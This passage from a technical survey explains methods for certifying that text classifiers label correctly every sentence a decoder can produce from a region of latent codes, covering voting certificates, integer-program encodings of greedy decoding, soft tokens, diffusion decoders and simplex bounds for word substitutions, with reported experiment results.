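This condition assumes that all the models have read the same earlier tokens. If the attacker changes the third token, the models vote on the fourth after reading a different prefix, so the old vote count no longer applies. A certificate for the fourth token alone would therefore be unsound. Ghitu and Wicker instead assign the whole sequence the smallest radius of any of its tokens. If three tokens are safe against 5, 2 and 4 altered examples, the sequence is safe against 2. This follows by induction, because two altered examples can't change the first token, so the second token's prefix is fixed. They can't change the second token either, so the third token's prefix is also fixed, and the third token can't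 change. Their short proof covers only the easier direction, that an attacker who can change the weakest token can change the sequence.

In the experiments, 20 models voted on each token of a chatbot's answers. Against one altered example, the plain vote certified the first token for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model family. The certified part of the answer averaged about six tokens with the plain vote and about eight with a run-off between the leading tokens. Against nine altered examples, it averaged half a token or less with the plain vote and about one token with the run-off.

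Voting on every token is also slow, because no model can continue until all have voted. In another experiment, a response took 150 seconds with 500 models on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds with a single model. Voting on whole phrases avoids the waiting and the problem of the changing prefix. But models that phrase the same answer differently then vote for different candidates, so the winning margin tends to shrink as phrases get longer.

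Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker property called validity, which allows the text to change as long as the attacker can't force a particular harmful phrase. Suppose 20 votes split 10, 6, 3 and 1 between four tokens. Moving two votes is enough to tie the first two tokens, but the last token needs at least five moved votes to tie for first. Against one altered example, the certified length rose to between 20 and 25 tokens. Validity is closer to what a certificate for a text classifier needs because it tolerates harmless changes of wording, but someone has to list the harmful phrases in advance.

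### Random choices

Sampling multiplies the sentences to be covered even when the latent code is fixed, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. For example, a token whose logit is 30 below the highest has a positive probability of less than one in ten trillion. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string of tokens up to the maximum length has a positive probability.

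The claim "every sentence the decoder can produce from S has the label y" then covers every such string, however small S is, so it holds only if the classifier gives all of them the label y. For any other classifier the claim is false, and a better verifier cannot change that. The unlikely strings also matter in practice. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) points out that a sampled decoder will eventually choose low-confidence alternatives that greedy decoding never selects.

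One way to recover a claim about every code is to fix the random numbers. For each step and each token v, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

g[v] = −log(−log u).

This is called Gumbel noise. Choosing the token with the highest ℓ[v] + g[v] is equivalent to sampling from the softmax. The quantity −log u is a random waiting time, and the token with the highest ℓ[v] + g[v] is the one that arrives first when each token v arrives at rate e^ℓ[v]. A token's chance of arriving first is its share of the total rate, which is its softmax probability.

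For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the draws of u are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise values are about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, so the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and the decoder picks the second token. If we keep the same noise for every code in S, the decoder is again an ordinary function of z. It is a greedy decoder with shifted logits, so the margin induction and the branching problem both apply unchanged.

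The certificate then holds for one set of random draws. Repeating the proof with new sets gives an estimate of how often the whole region is safe. If the whole region is safe for 95% of all sets, then each code in it has at least a 95% chance of producing a sentence with the right label. The reverse is not true, because each code might fail on only 1% of sets, but if different codes fail on different sets, most sets could still cause a failure somewhere in the region.

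Many systems instead remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest logits. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This makes most strings impossible, so a claim about every output can be true. But with k = 5 and 20 steps, a single latent code can still produce the same 9.5 × 10¹³ strings that a whole region could produce under greedy decoding.

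The cut-offs also introduce jumps again. Let k = 2 and let the logits be 2, 1 + z and 1 − z. When z is slightly above zero, top-k keeps the first two tokens, and the second has a probability of about 0.27. When z falls below zero, the third token replaces the second, whose probability drops to exactly zero. Top-p has similar jumps. With p = 0.9 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it keeps only the first two tokens, which sum to 0.91. If their sum drops slightly below 0.9, top-p also keeps the third token, whose probability jumps from zero to about 0.1.

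A more suitable claim for a sampled decoder is about probability, for example

Pr[C(G(z)) = y] ≥ 0.99 for every z in S.

Without a cut-off, this probability changes continuously with z. Kasa and colleagues prove that if the log-probability of each token changes by at most ε, the log-probability of a sentence with L tokens changes by at most Lε. With L = 20 and ε = 0.05, the sentence's probability changes by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. A sentence therefore cannot suddenly appear or disappear, as it can under greedy decoding. But the probability in the claim is a sum over all the sentences that the classifier labels y, and the number of these sentences can grow exponentially with length. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes only lower and upper bounds on a sum of this kind, for a single prompt.

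## Encoding greedy decoding exactly as an integer program

An integer program avoids merging the possible tokens into one convex set by using variables that can only be 0 or 1, so its solution can't mix two tokens. Wang and colleagues used such a program to verify an image-captioning network. The network turns an image into a vector, and a recurrent decoder starts from that vector and picks tokens greedily, much as a text decoder starts from a latent code. They proved a limit on the caption's length, not on the label a classifier gives it.

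### The constraints

In a mixed-integer program, a solver maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here the constraints describe a counterexample: an image in the permitted region whose caption has not ended after K steps. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the caption of every image in the region ends within K steps.

The permitted region contains every image whose pixels each lie within a distance r of their original values. Affine layers are already linear equations. A ReLU needs one binary variable d. If its input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output x must satisfy

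x ≥ 0, x ≥ a, x ≤ u·d, x ≤ a − l(1 − d).

With d = 1, the second and fourth constraints give x = a. With d = 0, the first and third give x = 0. Optimisation researchers call this the big-M method, because a large constant switches off whichever upper limit doesn't apply.

Earlier verifiers already encoded ReLUs in this way. Wang and colleagues added the argmax. Every token v in the vocabulary gets its own binary variable d[v], and one more variable, m, stands for the highest logit:

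m ≥ ℓ[v] for every token v

m ≤ ℓ[v] + (U − L[v])(1 − d[v]) for every token v

the sum of all the d[v] = 1

Here L[v] is a lower bound on the logit of v, and U is the largest of the upper bounds on the logits. Exactly one token has d[v] = 1. For that token the second constraint becomes m ≤ ℓ[v], so no other logit can be higher. For every other token the constraint has no effect, since m never exceeds U and ℓ[v] never falls below L[v].

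The decoder's next input is the sum of d[v]·E(v) over the vocabulary. Only the chosen token's term is nonzero, so the sum equals that token's embedding. The sum is linear in the binary variables, so the next step's constraints can include it directly. Repeating these constraints K times describes K steps of greedy decoding.

The solver then searches for a permitted image for which the decoder doesn't choose the end token in any of the first K steps. At each step it subtracts the end token's logit from the highest logit of any other token, and it maximises the smallest of these K differences. If the maximum is positive, some permitted image produces a caption longer than K steps, while a negative maximum proves that no permitted image does.

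### Why the program rules out blends of words

The interval proof for the toy decoder that chooses between "good", "fine" and "bad" failed because it had to cover 1.5, the embedding of "bad". In the integer program, the embedding is

e = d[good] + 2d[fine] + 1.5d[bad].

d[bad] can be 1 only if the logit for "bad", −3, is the highest, which never happens for z between −0.1 and 0.1. So e can only be 1 or 2, and the classifier is right about both. "Good" and "fine" could produce e = 1.5 only if d[good] and d[fine] were each ½, but these variables are binary.

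Solvers still begin by letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, because the resulting linear program is much faster to solve. In the example, this relaxed program allows e = 1.5 and gives the same lower bound of −0.25 as intervals do. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, such as d[good], and solves the program once with it set to 1 and once with it set to 0. In the first case e = 1, in the second e is within about 0.01 of 2, and the score is positive in both. Branching on a token separates the two words in one step, whereas halving the range of z might never separate them. This procedure is called branch and bound, and it saves work whenever a relaxed program proves a whole case at once.

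At z = 0 the two words tie, and the constraints allow either one. The program may therefore find a counterexample that the real decoder's tie-breaking rule would exclude, but it can't certify a false property. Like most of the verifiers in earlier sections, it assumes exact real arithmetic.

The bounds l, u, L[v] and U affect the solver's speed but not the correctness of the result. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes a version of the ReLU encoding that replaces both −l and u with the larger of the two. For an input between −1 and 2, the relaxed output at input 0 can reach ⅔ with the separate bounds and 1 with the looser ones. Both versions become exact once d is a whole number, but looser bounds usually give the solver more cases to split.

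Wang and colleagues compute their bounds with intervals. They bound each coordinate of the decoder's next input by its smallest and largest values over all the embeddings in the vocabulary. These ranges don't shrink when the region of images does, so the bounds for later steps can stay loose even for a tiny region.

### Captions of one to three digits

The verification experiment used a small captioning model. Each image shows one to three handwritten digits on a 28-by-112-pixel canvas, and the caption lists them from left to right, so the vocabulary needs little more than ten digits and an end token. The image network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the decoder is a recurrent network with ReLUs and 32 hidden units. The model reaches 91.2% accuracy on test images.

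Wang and colleagues first attacked 100 images to try to lengthen their captions. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the radius r took six values from 0.001 to 0.5. At radii of 0.01 and below, neither 10,000 random changes per image nor 10,000 steps of gradient search lengthened any caption. Larger changes did lengthen captions: within a radius of 0.1, "6, 1" became "6, 1, 1", and within 0.25, an image of a single 3 produced "3, 3, 5, 3".

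They then used SCIP, a general-purpose solver, to try to prove that no permitted change makes the caption longer than the correct one, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The solver found proofs at small radii, but ran out of time on a large share of the images as the radius grew. They plot the shares of proved, refuted and undecided images against the radius, without giving percentages. The encoding is exact, so the undecided cases are due to the size of the computation.

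Wang and colleagues turned to verification because of Show-and-Tell, a captioning model much larger than the digit model. Attacks on 500 photographs, with a radius of 0.5, had produced only one caption of more than 20 words, and they wanted to know whether the model was robust or the attack was too weak. Their experiments don't answer this because they verified only the digit model. Show-and-Tell also uses an LSTM, whose curved gates don't fit an encoding made for ReLUs. A year earlier, Dvijotham and colleagues had noted that exact solvers had not yet scaled to modern networks of realistic size.

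### Attaching a text classifier

One could attach a text classifier to the same variables. This is an extrapolation from the published encoding, and there is no experiment to support it. It would work as follows:

1. Replace the image network with a box of latent codes, giving each coordinate of z a lower and an upper limit.
2. Encode T steps of the decoder as before.
3. At each step, add up d[v] times the classifier's own embedding of v. This gives the classifier the chosen token and is again linear.
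4. Encode the classifier's layers with the same ReLU constraints.
5. For each wrong label, ask the solver whether its score can equal or exceed the right label's score. If the answer is always no, C(G(z)) = y for every z in the box.

Sentences of different lengths need separate programs. The program for sentences that end at step n sets the end token's variable to 0 at every earlier step and to 1 at step n. One more program covers sentences that reach the maximum length without ending.

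The result would be exact only for networks built from affine, ReLU or other piecewise-linear layers, such as max pooling, and the classifier would have to take the decoder's tokens as input. Transformers are excluded because attention uses products and softmax. Bounding and refining these operations, as Wu and colleagues did for sigmoids, would keep the proofs sound but make the program even harder to solve.

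The number of variables is already a problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and 20 steps, encoding the argmax requires 200,000 binary variables, not counting those for the ReLUs. The digit captioner, with about 11 tokens and at most four steps, requires about 44 for the argmax.

Many of the 200,000 variables would be easy to remove. If the bounds show that some other token always has a higher logit than v, the solver can set d[v] to 0. If 50 candidates remain at each step, the count drops to 1,000. Having only 50 candidates may be realistic at the first step for a small region, but from the second step on, the bounds loosen as they do for merged sets, so more candidates remain.

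The solver can recompute tighter bounds after it fixes the first token, but it is then following sentences prefix by prefix, like a verifier that keeps separate branches. Unlike plain listing, it can discard a prefix and all its continuations once the relaxed program proves them safe. The relaxed program still contains blends of the later tokens, so this may not happen until most of the sentence is fixed.

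### The search for a direct certificate

A literature search in October 2026 found no published proof that a text classifier gives the right label on every text an autoregressive decoder produces from a region of latent codes. The search may have missed a proof described in different terms. Several later papers cover parts of the problem.

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) verifies networks that read text in photographs. It uses linear bounds instead of an integer program to prove that the recognised text stays the same when every pixel may change by up to ε. One network feeds each predicted character back into an LSTM, as a text decoder does. Another, with a CTC decoder, labels each frame in a row separately, then merges repeated labels and removes blanks. The third, a vision transformer, predicts all the characters in parallel. The table gives the share of correctly read images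 that *STR-Cert* certified, averaged over six datasets with 200 images each.

| Network | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with feedback | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | 92 |
| CTC decoder | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | 49 |
| Vision transformer | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 14 |

The network with feedback performs worst at every ε and does poorly on texts of 11 or more characters. It has two LSTM layers while the CTC network has one, so feedback may not be the only cause. All three networks are small, with 500,000 to 700,000 parameters.

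For the CTC decoder, Shao and colleagues handle the argmax by listing every label that could have the highest score at each frame and checking whether all combinations give the same text. If a frame has more than three candidates, at least one combination must change the text, so the proof fails immediately. In practice, the LSTM's bounds loosen along the sequence, and the lists usually grow past three labels. When a decoder feeds tokens back, any certified text is the single-sentence case from the previous section, so the proof never has to continue from two different characters. Shao and colleagues leave branch and bound to future work. Lin and Hong's method does split cases in a recurrent network, but their network is a classifier and doesn't feed tokens back.

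A result about harmful text comes closer to certifying a label. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, consider a model that answers a text prompt about an image. They add Gaussian noise to the image many times, let the model answer each noisy copy, and use a second model to label each answer harmful or harmless. If the probability of a harmless answer is at least p, and p is above ½, the majority label stays harmless for every image within a distance

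R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The method needs no bounds inside the model, so the argmax causes no trouble. But the guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy images, not the model's answer to any one image. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because p comes from samples.

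Seferis and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the labelling model. They argue that if its error rate is below one half, the measured probability of the majority label is a safe lower bound on the true one. Their derivation assumes that the model mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Suppose instead that it misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. A measured probability of 0.9 then corresponds to a true value of 0.875, so a radius calculated from 0.9 would be too large. This matters for a claim that the text is harmless, but not for a claim about which label the model gives.

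*Label Forensics* (2025) tests a text classifier over a latent region by adding Gaussian noise to a sentence's embedding, decoding each noisy version and querying the classifier on the decoded text. A binary search then finds the largest noise level at which the share of unchanged labels stays above a threshold such as 0.7. This noise level is an estimate from samples, and with a threshold of 0.7, even an exact value would allow up to 30% of the decoded sentences to change label.

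Other methods explore many possible sentences but start from a fixed input. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from one initial string and follows only the most likely tokens at each step. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* models generation from each input as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and then combines the results over a population of inputs. Wadhwa and colleagues use branch and bound on the prefixes of possible responses to a single prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished prefix. Because the input is fixed, the logits after any given prefix are known numbers and none of these methods needs bounds on them, whereas over a latent region each logit would take a range of values.

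## Replacing discrete tokens with continuous ones

The integer program keeps the real decoder and pays for exactness with computing time. One can instead change the decoder so that ordinary bounds pass through it. The simplest change is to feed back an average of all the words instead of a single word. At each step the decoder computes the softmax probability p(v) of every token v and passes on the vector

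s = Σ p(v)·E(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers call s a soft token. *Stream of Belief* (2026) feeds such averages back into a language model step after step without retraining it. Transformer verifiers can already bound s, because attention also consists of a softmax and a weighted average. And since s changes continuously with the latent code, cutting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, which it could not do at an argmax border.

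But the soft decoder is a different function from the real one. In the toy example with "good", "fine" and "bad", the real decoder produces only the embeddings 1 and 2, and the classifier fails only within 0.25 of 1.5. For the same codes, with z between −0.1 and 0.1, the soft tokens all lie between 1.45 and 1.55. The classifier is wrong about all of them, so a perfect verifier would refute the property.

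The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the classifier is right only *within* 0.25 of 1.5. A verifier can then prove that the classifier is right about every soft token, even though the classifier gets both "good" and "fine" wrong. The proof is correct for averages of words but unsound as a certificate for text.

### The distance between a soft token and a word

A proof about soft tokens can still carry over to words if the two are close enough. Let v be the token with the highest logit, p its probability, and D the largest distance from its embedding to any other token's embedding. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

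s − E(v) = Σ p(u)·(E(u) − E(v)), summed over all tokens u other than v.

Each difference on the right has length at most D, and the weights add up to 1 − p. Therefore

‖s − E(v)‖ ≤ (1 − p)·D.

With p = 0.95 and D = 2, the soft token lies within 0.1 of the real word. A tighter bound weights each token u's distance from v by p(u), instead of using D for every token, which helps when the likely alternatives are close synonyms. *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026) instead mixes the chosen token's embedding, with weight p, and a blank symbol's embedding, with weight 1 − p, so the result lies exactly 1 − p of the way from the word to the blank.

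Suppose a verifier has proved that the right label leads by at least m at every soft token, and that this lead changes by at most c per unit of distance. The classifier is then also right about the real word wherever

c·(1 − p)·D < m.

If m = 0.5, c = 4 and D = 2, the condition holds at p = 0.95, where the left side is 0.4, but fails at p = 0.9, where it is 0.8.

The verifier needs a lower bound on p that holds for the whole region. If v's logit exceeds every other token's by at least Δ, then p ≥ 1/(1 + (V − 1)e^(−Δ)), where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens, a gap of 4 guarantees only p ≥ 0.0018, and guaranteeing p ≥ 0.99 requires a gap of about 15. Bounding the gap for each token separately gives a tighter bound, since most tokens' logits are much further below v's.

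Such improvements do not help at a border between two words. Tied tokens each have a probability of at most ½, so the bound on the gap is at least D/2, and a classifier that tolerates so large a change hardly depends on the word. Unless the tied words have similar embeddings, the argument therefore works only where one word is clearly the most probable throughout the region, and there the classifier could simply take that word as input.

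Feedback makes the gap grow. Each soft token changes the next hidden state, which changes the next soft token, so the errors add up as they do for loose bounds. Once the accumulated error exceeds a token's margin, the two decoders may also rank different words highest and generate different sentences from then on.

Experiments confirm that the two decoders behave differently. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, trained the language model Gemma2-2B in the usual way on worked maths solutions and then ran it with soft tokens. Its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.6% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. It also fell on three other test sets, though on one the drop was smaller than the variation between training runs. Soft tokens helped as extra training data, but even the models trained on them usually did best with ordinary greedy decoding. *CoTS* (2026) warns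 that feeding soft vectors back repeatedly can make the text unstable or repetitive.

A soft token's effect on a model can differ from the average effect of the words it blends. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, compared four models' predictions after reading soft tokens with the weighted average of their predictions after reading the candidate words. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, ranged from 0.05 to 0.22. Averaging the *logarithms* of the probabilities gave a closer match, with divergences from 0.002 to 0.08. In such an average, one likely candidate can nearly rule out a prediction that the others support. Their soft tokens also include part of a mask symbol's embedding, so plain averages of word embeddings might behave somewhat differently. Still,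 a classifier's score on a blend need not be close to its average score on the words, so bounding one of these scores does not bound the other.

### Lowering the temperature

Dividing all logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax makes the probabilities more extreme when τ is below 1. In the toy decoder at z = 0.1, the probability of "good" is 0.54 with τ = 1, 0.88 with τ = 0.1, and almost exactly 1 with τ = 0.01, so the gap nearly vanishes there.

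The softmax becomes steeper at the same rate. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) proves that its output changes at most 1/τ times as much as its input. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) halves the constant for τ = 1, which gives 1/(2τ) in general, or 50 at τ = 0.01. Suppose two logits are tied, but the verifier bounds each only to within 0.01. The probability of the first token then lies between 0.495 and 0.505 at τ = 1, but between 0.12 and 0.88 at τ = 0.01. Lowering the temperature therefore brings the soft decoder closer to the real one but loosens the bounds on its output.

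In the toy example, no positive temperature makes the property true. The words "good" and "fine" tie at z = 0 for every τ, so the decoder outputs their average, 1.5, and the classifier is wrong there. Lowering τ only narrows the range of codes where the classifier is wrong, from 0.055 on either side of zero at τ = 0.1 to 0.0055 at τ = 0.01. A continuous decoder must pass through intermediate vectors to move from one word's embedding to another's, and a claim about every code includes those vectors. A claim about most codes is easier to satisfy, since at τ = 0.01 the classifier is right on about 94.5% of the range.

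### Gradients for training and for search

Gumbel-softmax applies the same idea to sampled text. It adds Gumbel noise to the logits, as before, but then applies a softmax at temperature τ instead of choosing the highest total. The earlier totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37 become weights of 0.31, 0.62 and 0.07 at τ = 1, and 0.001, 0.999 and almost zero at τ = 0.1.

Continuous tokens supply gradients, which a training or search procedure uses to adjust its numbers. Wang and colleagues used them to look for inputs that make a translation model produce very long outputs. They gave every input position a list of adjustable scores, starting at 1 for the original word and −1 for all others, and fed the model Gumbel-softmax blends of words. They used the gradients to adjust the scores, then drew actual words from them. A blend that misleads the search does no harm here, because the final test runs the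 real model on real words.

Straight-through estimation uses real words from the start. On the forward pass, the decoder feeds back the embedding of the highest-scoring token. On the backward pass, the training program computes gradients as if the decoder had used a softmax, because the gradient of the argmax is zero everywhere except at ties between tokens, where it is undefined.

Neither method yields a certificate. A certificate needs an inequality that holds for every code in the region. A gradient describes the function only near a single code, and a straight-through gradient describes a function that the decoder doesn't compute. In the toy decoder with τ = 1, the straight-through gradient predicts that moving z from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the embedding by about 0.05. The real change is 1, while the true gradient is zero at both ends and predicts no change. Training with such gradients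 may well produce a decoder with wider margins, but someone still has to verify that decoder with its argmax in place.

### Choosing all words at once

Soft tokens remove the argmax and keep the feedback. A parallel decoder removes the feedback and keeps the argmax: it computes the logits for all n positions from z in one pass and takes the highest at each position. A verifier can then bound all the logits over the region together. With lower bounds Lᵢ and upper bounds Uᵢ at position i, token v is a candidate there if

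Uᵢ[v] ≥ Lᵢ[u] for every other token u.

Every sentence that the region produces consists of one candidate from each position. Three candidates at each of 20 positions give about 3.5 billion sentences, but a list of 60 words describes them all. Word-substitution certifiers take a set of allowed words for each position and try to prove that no combination changes the classifier's label. If such a certifier succeeded on the candidate lists, it would prove C(G(z)) = y. This combination is an inference from how the two methods work, not a published system, and it is an open question how long the lists would be for a real decoder.

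A successful proof of this kind covers the text that the decoder emits, because the lists include every word it can choose. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the lists don't record which words occur together. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset that contains only "new york" and "san diego". The candidate lists for these phrases also allow "new diego" and "san york". If no code in the region produces "new diego", a failure on that phrase is a false alarm, which splitting the region may remove.

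But many parallel decoders do produce such pairs. Kawamura and colleagues gave a model a prompt that allows the answers "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars", and when it chose the two words independently, "Harry Wars" was the most likely result. The classifier then has to handle that text, and someone must decide which label is right. More accurate probabilities at each position would not solve the problem, because the error comes from choosing the words independently.

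Practical systems therefore work in several rounds. A masked diffusion model starts with every position blank, fills in the positions where it is most confident, and then runs again on the partly filled text. This reintroduces the feedback, but once per round instead of once per word. Picking the most confident positions is also a discrete choice, so a small change in the logits can alter the order in which positions are filled.

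### Staying continuous until the last step

Continuous diffusion models for text leave all discrete choices until the end. They represent a sentence as a list of vectors, one per position, and start from random noise. A network estimates the clean vectors from the noisy ones, the sampler moves part of the way towards this estimate, and these two steps repeat. A rounding step then turns every vector into a token. According to *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025), this step usually picks the nearest embedding, applies a scoring layer or uses thresholds.

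The starting noise serves as the latent code. If the sampler adds no further noise, the vectors before rounding are a continuous function of the starting noise, and no token feeds back into the process, so only the rounding step is discontinuous. When rounding picks the nearest embedding, the token cannot change as long as the vector's distance from that embedding is less than half the distance from that embedding to its nearest neighbor. If the vector may be farther away, the verifier can list the candidate tokens as it would for a parallel decoder. Unlike a proof about soft tokens, which covers a substitute, this proof covers the system's actual output.

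Lee and colleagues built the closest text equivalent of a one-pass image decoder. They first trained a model with 179 million parameters that takes up to 1,024 passes, then trained a second model to reach the same result in one. They judged quality by generative perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text more accurately. For 128 tokens of news text, the first model scores 97 and the one-pass model 119. For 1,024 tokens of web text, they score 62 and 168. A one-pass sample contains the phrase "they are hard for any year that is in the other time", so a certificate for this decoder would cover much text that nobody would write.

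The model also starts from a very large input, with one noise value for each vocabulary entry at each position. For 128 tokens, that is about 3.9 million numbers, compared with 32 in the smaller face decoders. A line segment between two noise vectors is still one-dimensional, but a ball that lets every number vary has far more dimensions than anything in the image experiments.

Steepness is a problem here too. Lee and colleagues found that a noisy vector settles on its token within a short part of the path from noise to text, especially when the vocabulary is large. A model can cover this part in small steps over many passes, but a single pass has to cover it all at once. *Masked Language Flow Models* (2026) describes an exact one-pass map as too demanding for a language model.

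Taking more passes improves the text, but a proof then has to cover more layers. Ollu and Komodakis (2026), in *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, added coarse word categories to a continuous diffusion model, which helped it reach a generative perplexity of 50 on web text, while an autoregressive baseline reached 40. Their model solved 27.4% of the problems on GSM8K, compared with 0.3% for the slow model of Lee and colleagues and 63.3% for an autoregressive model with greedy decoding. To reach 27.4%, it made 512 passes through a 12-layer transformer, so bounds would have to be carried through more than 6,000 layers, compared with 12 for the GPT-2 certificates described earlier.

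The best samplers of this kind also add fresh noise between passes. Fixing that noise in advance makes the output a function of the starting noise again, as it does for sampled tokens.

Verifiers can handle diffusion models in smaller settings. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) propagated bounds from boxes of latent codes through GANs and diffusion models that plan movements for autonomous systems. They then sampled codes only from boxes in which every code provably produces a plan that meets a given requirement. One could similarly restrict a text generator to noise whose text gets the right label. But plans consist of continuous numbers, while text must be rounded to discrete tokens, and the verifier would still need candidate lists at that step.

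Rounding each position separately has the same weakness as choosing words in parallel, because the right token often depends on its neighbours. *CoDAR* (2026) compares this rounding with an autoregressive transformer that reads all the vectors together with the tokens it has already recovered. This decoder can keep neighbouring words consistent, but it feeds discrete tokens back into itself, which brings back the verification problem that continuous tokens were meant to avoid.

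### Latent states that do not depend on the words

*JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2026) separates planning a text from wording it. A "Reasoner" computes a sequence of latent states, rₜ = f(rₜ₋₁), and a "Talker" turns them into words. The words are not inputs to f, so choosing a different word cannot change any later state.

Errors in the latent states can still grow from step to step. Liu, Chen and Woodruff point out that the Reasoner scales every state to length 1, so two sequences of states can never be more than 2 apart. This bound is valid but vacuous, since it holds for any two points on a sphere of radius 1. They also added random noise to each state, with a standard deviation of up to 15% of the largest latent value, and accuracy on an artificial grammar task fell only from 45.9% to 44.7%. The states therefore seem to tolerate random noise well, but a certificate has to hold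 for the worst change, which random noise is unlikely to produce.

The first of the two Talkers, the Mono-Talker, writes all the words in one pass, so candidate lists would work and a proof would cover the emitted text. The 0.9-billion-parameter system that uses it solved 51.9% of GSM8K with eight worked examples, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, so removing the feedback from words evidently doesn't have to ruin a model. The second, the Dual-Talker, generates words one at a time and takes them back as input. Liu, Chen and Woodruff say this version is usually necessary for natural language.

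A soft-token decoder can have the same structure. If it feeds back only the average s and emits the highest-scoring token at each step, the emitted tokens don't affect later steps. Bounds on the logits then give a list of candidate tokens for every step. A proof can cover the text this decoder emits, but not the text the same model would produce with ordinary feedback.

Some systems, including *CoTS* and *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025), mix the average embedding with the sampled token's embedding, so the next input still jumps when the sampled token changes. *CoTS* gives the average a weight of α and the sampled token's embedding a weight of 1 − α, so the jump is 1 − α times the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings. *CoTS* also averages only the k most likely tokens, which adds a smaller jump whenever a token enters or leaves that group.

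## Certifying text classifiers on regions of embedding space

Most published certificates for text classifiers involve no decoder. A classifier begins by turning text into vectors, and after that step it is an ordinary continuous network. If E is the embedding step and N is the rest, the classifier's answer to a sentence s is N(E(s)). A verifier can therefore choose a region R of embedding space and try to prove that

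N(v) = y for every v in R.

Certifying a text classifier on a region of embedding space doesn't involve choosing tokens, so the argmax and the feedback cause no problems. The difficulty is knowing which sentences the region covers. A latent region and a decoder together determine a set of sentences, but a box in embedding space doesn't, so researchers have to choose the box and then find out which sentences have embeddings inside it.

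### A simplex around the allowed substitutions

For word substitutions, a short calculation determines which sentences fall inside the region. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) certified classifiers against up to δ substitutions per sentence, either synonyms for words or typos for characters. A typo could only replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. Even so, the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with up to three typos. One of them turns "seen" into "sern" and changes a classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

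Let x be the sequence of word vectors for the original sentence, and let p₁, …, p_M be the sequences for the M sentences that differ from it by one allowed substitution. The region is the convex hull of x and the M points

x + δ(pₘ − x).

Huang and colleagues call this shape a simplex. It contains the embedding of every sentence with k ≤ δ substitutions at different positions. That embedding is x plus the sum of the k differences pₘ − x. This is a weighted average of the corners, with weight 1/δ on each of the k corners that match the substitutions and the remaining weight, 1 − k/δ, on x. A proof for the whole simplex therefore covers all these sentences. The argument requires word vectors from a fixed table. If a word's vector depended on its neighbours, one substitution would also change the vectors at other positions, and adding the differences to x would no longer give the sentence's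 embedding.

A box around the same sentences would also be sound, but it would allow every word to change at once. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and replacing any one of them lowers some value in the first layer by 0.2. Two substitutions lower it by 0.4, and the simplex for δ = 2 gives exactly this bound, while a box gives 2. The simplex does worse when substitutions have unequal effects. If three words can lower the value by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and all three may change, the value can fall by at most 0.8. The box gives exactly this bound, while the simplex gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Bounding each position separately would therefore be better for the candidate lists of a parallel decoder, where every position may change.

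To bound the first layer's outputs over the simplex, the verifier runs each corner through the layer and records the lowest and highest value of every unit. An affine function on a convex hull reaches its extremes at the corners, so these ranges are exact. The verifier then uses ordinary interval propagation for the remaining layers. During training, Huang and colleagues added a penalty computed from the bounds and gradually raised its weight from zero to three quarters of the total.

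They tested on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, and on AG News, which contains news articles sorted by topic. They allowed up to three changes per example on SST and up to two on AG News. The last column below is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed combination of changes, which they measured by trying every combination.

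| Task | Training | Original text | After an attack | Under every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, typos | On attacked examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, typos | With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, synonyms | On attacked examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, synonyms | With interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
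| AG News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
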